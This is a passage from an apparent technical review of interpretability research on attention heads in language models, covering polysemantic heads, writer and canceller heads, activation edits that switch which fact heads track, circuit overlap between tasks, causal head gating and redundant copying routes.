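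In every example the researchers examined, the head copied content from the attended token. The triggers for this attention looked different in each example, but the head's key matrix mapped them to similar directions. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, which is to find content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copy it. The phrase "relevant content" is loose enough to fit many kinds of behaviour, and the researchers aren't fully convinced themselves, because they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

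Attention can also look random when it follows a rule. Another head in the same model attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", because the passage described a trip there. The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, it attended most from the country to the one foreign city. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. But this rule describes only part of what the head does, even with places.

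### When the right answer changes

A head's contribution can change sign even if its output stays the same. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) studies how CodeLlama-7b completes lines of Python such as "print(str(str(12". The model has a single token each for two, three and four closing parentheses, so it must choose the one that matches the number of open parentheses.

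Miller and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to 168 prompts, comparing the correct token with the token with one fewer parenthesis. L30H0 supported the correct token in all three versions of the task. L27H24 supported it when the line needed two closing parentheses but opposed it when the line needed three or four.

L27H24's attention pattern stayed similar, though. In the example prompts, both heads attended mainly to the innermost unclosed function call. Miller and colleagues conclude that L27H24 always promotes the token with two closing parentheses, regardless of how many the line needs.

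That explains most of the sign change. Suppose the head adds 2 to the logit of "))" and does not change the other tokens' logits.

| Needed | Compared with | Predicted contribution | Observed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | one | +2 | positive |
| three | two | −2 | negative |
| four | three | 0 | negative |

When the line needs four parentheses, "))" isn't one of the two tokens being compared, so promoting it shouldn't affect the result. The head must also promote three parentheses more than four, perhaps because the tokens have similar unembedding vectors.

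This isn't good evidence that L27H24 changes its role, since a head with a fixed preference for fewer parentheses would produce the same signs. The model got 76.2% of the three-parenthesis prompts right, but Miller and colleagues didn't remove the head, so it is unknown whether the model would do better without it.

### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) describes a case that is harder to explain. The model has to infer a rule from examples in prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the answer is "A" if the two numbers add up to more than 7 and "B" otherwise.

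Wang changed the rule behind the examples while keeping the final question the same, and measured how much of the resulting change in the answer came directly from each head:

$$d_h=\text{mean}\left(\frac{R_h^{\text{direct}}-R^{\text{corr}}}{R^{\text{clean}}-R^{\text{corr}}}\right)$$

$R$ is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. "Clean" refers to the original examples and "corr" to the changed ones, while $R_h^{\text{direct}}$ is the value of $R$ after restoring only head $h$'s direct contribution. If $R$ is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the changed one, and restoring a head's direct contribution lowers $R$ to −1.2, the head scores −0.1. Wang calls heads that score at least 0.05 "writers" and those at −0.05 or below "cancellers".

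The effects of writers and cancellers can almost offset each other. On one family of rules in Pythia-410M, removing eight writers lowered $R$ by 0.25 and removing six cancellers raised it by 0.29, but removing both groups left it unchanged. Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. The model started barely above chance, but accuracy also rose in the other five combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 4.6 points.

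L11H4 was the strongest canceller in Pythia-410M by direct attribution. When Wang kept its attention weights fixed but shuffled the values they applied to, its negative contribution shrank by 82% on one family of rules and 52% on the other. The effect therefore depends on what the head takes from particular tokens, mainly the labels in the examples, and isn't simply a bias against right answers.

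L11H4 supported the right answer on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word and had little effect on prompts about capital cities. Copy suppression could explain why the head opposes the right label on the rule tasks, where both labels are already in the prompt, but it doesn't directly explain why the head would raise the logit of an antonym that isn't in the prompt.

Part of the reversal may come from differences in measurement. On the rule tasks, Wang measured the gap between the right and wrong labels, but on antonyms and capitals only the logit of the right answer. A head that raised every plausible answer equally would not change the gap but would seem to help with antonyms. Measuring the gap on all the tasks would show whether L11H4's effect really changes sign.

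### Heads with unrelated functions

A head is polysemantic if it does unrelated things in different contexts. An early example was L1H4 in a four-layer model with no MLP blocks, trained on text and Python code. At a comma in a function's list of arguments, this head attends to the last few tokens. At the word "param" in the function's documentation, it acts as an induction head and attends to whatever followed the previous "param".

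Both behaviours help the model. When researchers forced the head to attend only to the start of the text, the model's top-prediction accuracy fell from 93% to 25% on induction prompts and from 100% to 80% on prompts that relied on the last few tokens. Accuracy fell most, from 100% to 4%, on prompts that relied on a third behaviour, attending from one line's indentation to a larger indentation earlier in the code.

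Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found a polysemantic head in a larger model. They were looking for heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". To test a head, they simulated its output when it attends only to "Monday", using the same kind of weights check that had identified name movers as copying heads. The head passed if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. A successor head passes for more than half of the numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens tested. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

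They then examined the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0, on 128 random passages from the model's training data. For each token, they replaced the head's direct effect with its average and measured how much worse the prediction became. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. The rest came from acronyms, copying, predicting a later item that wasn't the next one, and cases that fitted none of these categories (28.7%).

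Some of these behaviours may be related. The head's weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so predicting "third" after "first" could be a side effect of how it handles succession. The same mechanism less obviously explains why the head predicts "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", so the acronyms are the best evidence that L12H0 is polysemantic.

The categories are rather loose, though. Gould and colleagues counted a case as succession if the right answer followed from any of the five tokens the head attended to most, which could sometimes happen by coincidence.

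Luger and colleagues found a clearer example of a head changing its role in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had shown that this head helps the model measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the model splits into two tokens, and between the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, whereas those of the answer-selection head formed one continuous cloud.

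Even here, the description was incomplete. By testing one year after another, the researchers found that the head attended strongly between the parts of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986. They suggest a stricter test of polysemanticity, splitting the head into three simpler heads and checking that together they reproduce its output, but they haven't done this yet.

A polysemantic head performs its different roles with one fixed set of weights. Its value-output matrix can turn a direction for "Monday" into one for "Tuesday", and a direction for a capitalised word into one for its first letter, with little interference if the directions are far enough apart. Luger and colleagues point out that a single MLP neuron can't do this, because it always writes along the same direction. Because a head can write along different directions, later components can distinguish its outputs even without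 help from other heads.

It is uncertain how common polysemantic heads are. After inspecting every head in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues estimated in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. If that estimate is right, L10H7 is unusual.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic count in Mistral-7B, which sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads into twelve types, such as attention to the previous token or attention that fits induction. The count leaves out the attention that heads put on a nearly contentless token when inactive. For the median head, the most common type made up less than a quarter of its remaining attention. Most heads therefore attend to many kinds of tokens, but they may not have many roles, because some of the types are just distances, such as 9 to 16 tokens back.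 A head that always copied names could be counted under several types, depending on how far back the names were.

### Same facts, different instruction

The examples so far compare a head across different texts, so its input changes along with the task. Mohapatra and Bassett ran a more direct test by keeping the facts in the prompt fixed and changing only the instruction. Each prompt states whether each of the connections A→B, B→C and A→C exists in a small graph. One instruction asks whether both steps of the path A→B→C are present, and another asks whether the direct connection A→C is present. If the path exists but the direct connection doesn't, the answers are "yes" and "no", respectively.

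In each model they selected three heads at increasing depths, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They measured two properties at the last token. The influence of site $i$ on a later site $j$ is

$$I_{ij}=\frac{z_j^{+}-z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j$ is the position of site $j$'s activation along a direction that separates the two instructions, measured in standard deviations. The plus and minus signs mean pushing site $i$ up or down by $\delta=2$ standard deviations along its own direction. If the upward push raises $z_j$ by 0.05 and the downward push lowers it by 0.03, the influence is 0.08/4 = 0.02.

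Importance measures the effect on the answer instead:

$$P_i=m-m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is the same margin after replacing site $i$'s activation with its average. Importance is therefore an ordinary mean-ablation score.

Influence changed with the instruction in all five models tested. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, for example, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238 when the question changed from the path to the direct connection, while its influence on the later residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. H1's influence on H2 was −0.0145 for the path question and almost zero for the direct-connection question. These effects are small, since shifting H1 by one standard deviation moved H3 by only one or two hundredths of a standard deviation.

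Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance in all four models where they compared the two. However, the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance pattern, so changes in the heads' importance could hardly affect this result. For the three heads alone, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

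### Switching the fact that heads respond to

The next experiment uses two simpler instructions, to report whether fact 1 (A→B) is present or whether fact 2 (B→C) is. Mohapatra and Bassett recorded the residual stream before layer 12 in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, from the number in the instruction to the end of the prompt. They then averaged the difference between the two instructions:

$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[H^{(2)}-H^{(1)}\big]$$

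Here $H^{(1)}$ and $H^{(2)}$ are the recorded activations under the instructions to report fact 1 and fact 2. The researchers calculated $v$ only from prompts where both instructions have the same answer, so $v$ shouldn't contain the answer. Adding $v$ to a prompt that asks about fact 1 made both models answer as if the prompt asked about fact 2, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. The answer switched on all 512 prompts where the instructions required different answers, and stayed correct on all 512 where they required the same one. Random changes of the same size didn't alter any answers.

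A head's response to each fact was measured as the squared change in its output when only that fact changed from absent to present. The table shows the average response before and after the edit, on prompts that ask about fact 1.

| Head | Response to fact 1 | Response to fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, L26H9 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, L32H7 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, L24H17 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
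| Qwen, L32H13 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The heads almost completely swap one fact for the other, although the written prompt hasn't changed. Mohapatra and Bassett found the same thing when they measured every head in the two models, using a score from −1 to 1 where positive values mean a shift towards the other fact. In roughly the last third of the layers after the edit, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

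Whether this counts as a change of role depends on how one describes the role. After the edit, the head no longer responds to fact 1, but it still carries the answer to the question. If earlier components have already selected the requested fact, a later head could follow the same rule throughout and still respond to a different fact. This is more plausible because nearly all late heads switch together, which suggests a change in the information they all receive.

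The selected heads also did little to cause the switch in the answer. With the edit still in place, Mohapatra and Bassett restored either H2 or H3 to its pre-edit output, which undid between 0.6% and 1.6% of the shift. Either many heads carry the new answer in parallel, or most of the shift arises elsewhere in the model.

### Predicting one head from another

The edit also changed how H2 affected H3. To measure this, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 up and down along two directions. For direction $k$, let $\mathbf{a}_k$ be the difference between H2's two outputs and $\mathbf{b}_k$ the resulting difference at H3. These give a response map, a matrix that predicts the change in H3 from any change in H2:

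$$M=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{\mathbf{b}_k\,\mathbf{a}_k^{\top}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_k\rVert^2}$$

Each prompt has two maps, one with the edit and one without. The researchers tested the maps with a new intervention, replacing H2's output with its output from a prompt where one fact was different. They then predicted H3's response using either the map for the current condition or the average of the two maps. If H2 affected H3 in the same way under both conditions, the average should predict the response about as well as the map for the current condition.

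The current condition's own map reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. The table shows this error as a share of the error from predicting no change in H3.

| Model | Average of both maps | Map for the current condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 81% |

In Gemma, the link between the two heads clearly depends on which fact the model is processing. The Qwen result is statistically reliable but weak, because even the better map predicts little of H3's response. H3's response in Qwen may be less linear, or may depend on directions that the two pushes didn't cover.

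The test also needs fresh measurements on every prompt, so it doesn't show that a map from one prompt can predict another. The map can change even if H3's rule stays the same. Because attention is nonlinear, the same head can respond strongly to a small change in one input and weakly to the same change in another.

In a further experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the push on H2 the same and changed only whether it mattered to the answer. They asked versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had fine-tuned on graph tasks whether two connections were both present. If the second is absent, the answer is "no" whether or not the first is present. When the first connection could affect the answer, H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it could not. But after correcting for random pushes, Gemma showed this pattern for only one of the two connections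 and a slight reverse for the other.

Most of these results come from very few sites. H2 and H3 are two of Gemma's 672 heads and two of Qwen's 1,600, and the influence measurements cover six pairs of sites per model. Mohapatra and Bassett chose the three heads partly because together they affected the answer, and chose the residual site because it separated the two instructions well. The confidence intervals measure how much the results vary between sets of names for the graph's nodes, not how much they would vary with other heads. The fact-switching result covers every head, so it is stronger evidence that context has a widespread effect.

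### Moving a head's output to another prompt

If one head determined which computation the model performs, moving its output to another prompt should change the computation there. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The study separates four claims about a head:

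- Removing it damages the task.
- A simple classifier can read information about the task from its output.
- After it has been removed, restoring its normal output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Its output from one prompt makes the model perform that prompt's computation on another.

L0H0, a head in Qwen, met the first three criteria on sums with clock times. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing the head. Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt that required adding times and inserted it into a matching prompt that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, which on its own would look like a successful transfer.

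In the control, inserting the head's output from another subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.34. The head's output therefore seems to carry general information about the source prompt, not an instruction to add.

Other heads also repaired their own prompts without transferring the computation.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
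|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.21 (control: +1.34) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Quirke's main results list eight heads or groups of heads that repaired their own prompts in this way. None of them transferred a computation cleanly, and groups of five heads did no better than single heads.

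This is strong evidence that repair does not prove a head carries a particular operation, but weaker evidence that no head does. L0H0 and L0H5 are in the first layer, where a head can only combine the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Other heads can still attend to the word that specifies subtraction, so replacing one early head's output leaves most of the original instruction in place.

Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, using fixed templates and 25 items per task. The results for individual heads have no confidence intervals.

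Quirke's most important limitation is the lack of a positive control showing that the test could detect a transferable computation in a head. A function vector raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction, raising the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. This worked in one of three training runs; in the other two, the model hadn't formed a compact signal to move.

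Mohapatra and Bassett showed that an edit can override an explicit instruction in larger models. But they changed the whole residual stream at many token positions, while Quirke changed the outputs of one to five heads. The two results are compatible if the instruction is spread over many components' outputs. Consistent with this, restoring one head after Mohapatra and Bassett's edit had very little effect. Transferring the outputs of progressively larger groups of heads on the same prompts would show how many heads it takes to switch the computation.

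## Whether tasks run on separate modules

Two tasks can share many heads without either task depending on the shared ones. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble that of people with an impairment such as aphasia. The sets found using two different tasks often shared more heads than chance predicts. But in all seven pairs of sets that shared any heads, removing only the shared heads failed to produce the impairment on either task. Only one of the 18 sets produced the impairment on both tasks.

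To find out whether tasks run on separate modules, researchers therefore have to remove one task's circuit and see what happens to the others.

### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani ran this test on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. They used both EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits, since the two methods often disagree.

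They traced a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of components. The task's consensus circuit $S$ contains the components that appear in at least half of these example circuits $C_i$. To measure how consistent the circuit is, they calculated the average share of an example's circuit that $S$ covers:

$$\text{reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

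If an example's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them belong to the consensus circuit, the reuse for that example is 90%.

Removing a large part of a model can damage any task, so Li and Subramani also removed random sets of components from outside the circuit. They tried to match each set to the circuit in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. They also calculated the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without another task's circuit. Because every loss is measured on the same task, a gap can't arise just because that task is more fragile than the others, though it could arise because the task's own circuit is larger.

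The table shows results for circuits made of whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and circuits made of single MLP neurons. The third column is the accuracy loss minus the loss from the random set, as a share of normal accuracy.

| Circuit and method | Median reuse | Extra loss over random set | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
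| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but they cover only a small part of what the method finds on any one example.

### What the small gap says about heads

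These circuits contain many MLP blocks as well as heads, so they don't show that heads are interchangeable between tasks. The sizes and proportions that Li and Subramani report imply that the addition circuit EAP-IG finds in Llama-3.2-3B has about 29 heads and all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. In all five models, every task's EAP-IG circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks.

Removing that much of a model should damage nearly any task, regardless of what the heads do. The random sets also can't always have matched the circuits, because too few MLP blocks were left outside the circuits.

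RelP's results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, its circuits contain roughly 4 to 13 of the 26 MLP blocks, and the average specificity gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the two Llama models, they contain roughly 11 to 28 of the 28 blocks, and the gaps are only 0.1 and 1.1 points. The models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. Removing only the heads from each circuit would be a better test of whether the heads are specific.

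The 17 components that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B under EAP-IG are also mostly MLP blocks, with 14 MLP blocks and three heads. Each task's circuit has between about 29 and 46 heads, so few of its heads are shared by all six tasks. Pairs of tasks share more heads. On average, addition shares about 8 of its 29 heads with another task, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

Li and Subramani looked at where the three shared heads attend from the last token, using 16 prompts per task. The table shows average shares of attention.

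| Head | Start-of-text token | Body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% |

L4H10 mostly attends to a token with almost no content. L15H18 looks more useful, since it puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI. It may retrieve relevant parts of the prompt across tasks in general, but attention patterns alone don't show what the head contributes to each answer.

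Addition is the only task with clearly task-specific components. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, this time keeping only components that appear in every example's circuit. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. For addition, removing them eliminated 95% of normal accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. These components are not necessarily attention heads, because the addition circuit tends to contain more MLP blocks than the other circuits.

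*CASS* (2026), which describes a method for merging models, ranks each head by how much more it contributes to one task than it does on average across tasks. For many pairs of tasks, the top 20% of heads overlap little, though the overlap between coding and mathematics is moderate. Some of this separation comes from the ranking itself, which can make heads look more specialised because subtracting the average lowers the rank of any head that is equally useful for every task.

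### Neurons and features are more specific

Circuit size alone doesn't explain the large gaps for neuron circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for the harder ARC questions contains only about 170 of the model's 239,616 MLP neurons, but removing it cut accuracy on those questions by more than half. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy much less on average, even though the colour circuit, for example, has about 6,900 neurons.

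Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with features, the interpretable units that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the residual stream. The average gap, as a share of normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits. Reuse was somewhat higher for feature circuits (17% on average, compared with 9% for neuron circuits), but far below the 91% to 100% for circuits of whole components.

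Indirect object identification (IOI) shows why low reuse is a problem. Removing the 256 features that recur across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top 10% of features for each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. The second intervention removes more features, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

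Larger models also have specialised neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, because different networks in the human brain support these four kinds of thinking. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations with their values on an altered prompt.

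This lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same group by 25.9 points on average, and on tasks in different groups by only 2.5 points. The separation was clearest for language neurons, with accuracy falling by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in the other groups. For social reasoning neurons, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points.

These results are good evidence for modules at the level of broad abilities. They don't show that each task has its own module, since removing one task's neurons also damaged related tasks. They also don't show whether the four groups use different heads, since a shared head could retrieve information for all four and pass it to different neurons.

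### Causal head gating

A method that leaves the MLP blocks intact gives more direct evidence about heads. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

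The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the target text $y$ after prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ turns each gate into log-odds, which are clipped so they can't dominate the result. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates towards 1, and a negative one towards 0.

Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda=0$, then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with a push towards keeping heads ($G^+$) and once with a push towards removing them ($G^-$). Without a push, a head that makes no difference to the task could end up with any gate value. A head's values in $G^+$ and $G^-$ determine how strongly it belongs to each of three classes.

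| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | almost none |

A head with $G^+=0.9$ and $G^-=0.2$, for example, scores 0.72 for irrelevance, 0.2 for facilitation and 0.1 for interference. When Nam and colleagues removed heads in order of their scores, performance changed in the predicted direction for all three classes.

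However, the label "irrelevant" can be misleading. If two heads do the same job and the model needs only one, a fit under pressure to remove heads keeps one and drops the other. The dropped head then counts as irrelevant, though a second fit might keep it instead.

### Several sets of heads for one task

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times with different random seeds to see how much the classes vary. They did this for four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about syntax, common sense and mathematics. The table shows the share of heads in Llama 3.1 8B that scored at least 0.5 for a class in every run, and the share that did so in at least one run.

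| Task | Facilitating, every run | Facilitating, at least one | Interfering, every run | Interfering, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

On syntax, the percentage of heads that facilitated in at least one run and the percentage that interfered in at least one run add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads must have counted as both across runs. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task. Whether a given head helps or hurts depends on which other heads are active.

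Some of the variation could be noise from the fitting. On syntax, a single run classed about a quarter of the heads as facilitating, averaged over the four models. If every run had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating in at least one run and almost none in every run. The real sets vary less than that. The sets are far more stable on mathematics, where a substantial group of heads seems hard to replace.

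The search adjusts hundreds of gates to improve performance on one task, so it may find combinations of heads that work well together but never operate without the other heads in the intact model.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that perform IOI when all others are set to zero. The search penalized reusing connections from earlier sets. Two of the sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name 100% of the time. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

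Chen and colleagues argue that these alternatives are all active during normal operation. But they also found a set of three connections that gets 86.7% of prompts right. The connections run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. In the intact model, L10H7 is the head that lowers the score of "Mary".

A likely explanation is that cutting the head's query and key inputs makes it attend equally to every token. L10H7 suppresses the words it attends to, so it would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the three connections solve the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use, since L10H7 normally attends mainly to "Mary". A set of components can therefore be sufficient for a task without being the mechanism the model normally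 relies on.

Two circuits with different connections may also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task using either common or rare tokens. An automatic search found different circuits for tokens of different frequencies, but each circuit also worked on tokens of other frequencies. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

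Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Separate ablations showed that the rules relied on different components, and the circuit search found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. This makes their negative result on the copying task more convincing, though it doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or in features inside a head.

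### Instructions and examples

Nam and colleagues also used gates to look for separate mechanisms within a task. A model can learn to give antonyms from an instruction or from a list of examples, and either way it then has to produce the antonym. To separate the two ways of learning the task, they fitted gates that preserve performance on one prompt format and destroy it on the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}=\mathcal{L}(G;\mathcal{D}_{\text{keep}})-\mathcal{L}(G;\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}})$$

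The experiments used six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. The prompts contained either ten examples or an instruction with one example. Each set of gates was fitted on five tasks and tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by disabling the answers to those five. When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy changed as follows.

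| Format the gates should disable | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98% | 98% |
| Instruction | 92% | 0% |
| Examples | 0% | 21% |

The separation worked well in one direction and badly in the other. Instruction prompts stayed robust on three of the six tasks when the gates disabled learning from examples. Prompts with examples stayed robust on four when the gates disabled instruction following.

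This suggests a model needs some heads for one format but not the other. It is weaker evidence that the model has two natural modules, because the search rewards any gate settings that separate the formats. The gates might reflect an incidental difference, such as the number of examples. The partial failures suggest the two formats also share heads, as Yang and colleagues found for the heads that name the task.

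### Two routes for copying

Redundancy and separation can occur together in the same small group of heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, even when it consists of several tokens.

The test for concept heads used words like "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each head's output from just before a repeated "waxwing" was inserted into a prompt where the word hadn't appeared before. If this made "ax" more likely after the "w", the head had probably carried information about the whole word and not only its first token. A similar test on random tokens identified token heads. Few heads ranked near the top on both tests.

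Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each group with averages and tested Llama-2-7B on lists of words.

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | unaffected | accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

The first two rows show a double dissociation, the pattern that modules should produce. The third row shows redundancy, because the model can copy an English word either token by token or through its meaning. A researcher who studied only English copying might wrongly conclude that neither group matters.

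The two groups overlap, since some heads attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word. Removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B, and token heads may also help with translation when each word is a single token. Still, these results are better evidence for partly separate heads than an overlap percentage, because each group's function is understandable and helps predict which tasks the model will do worse on when those heads are removed.

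### Editing one behaviour without harming others

Removing a behaviour from a model is harder when heads are redundant or shared across tasks. If several sets of heads can produce the behaviour, removing one set may leave it intact. If the removed heads also serve other tasks, the edit will damage those tasks.

The copying experiment shows that an edit can look successful when it has only changed the form of the behaviour. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. A test for exact copying would count both as failures, although both outputs kept most of the content.

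Editing finer units reduces the harm to other tasks, but not reliably. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing groups of features for facts about countries left accuracy on most other tests at or near 100%. Removing the groups for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62% and 73%. An edit can also fail to change the behaviour it targets. In Gemma 2 2B, an edit based on the IOI features that recur across examples would leave the IOI behaviour unchanged.

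Li and Subramani warn that editing whole weight matrices to change one fact may affect other behaviour that depends on them. Their results are less relevant to edits that change a single direction in the activations. The gating and copying experiments suggest that editing heads can give some targeted control, provided that researchers test the edited model on unrelated tasks and on other forms of the behaviour they meant to remove.

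## Whether the head is the right unit

Attention heads are separate parts of the architecture, but training doesn't force each one to perform a separate computation. Later layers receive the sum of the heads' outputs, so if two heads write along the same direction, their contributions can't be distinguished downstream. If two heads share one computation, each may seem to change its role from prompt to prompt even though their sum always follows the same rule.

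### One computation in two heads

A small task from Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, shows how this can happen. They trained one-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, each of which favours its own token. The model sees only the tokens, so it has to estimate how probable each state is. At every step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and otherwise stays where it is. If the attention layer adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, a token $n$ steps back should count in proportion to

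$$\zeta^n,\qquad \zeta=1-3x$$

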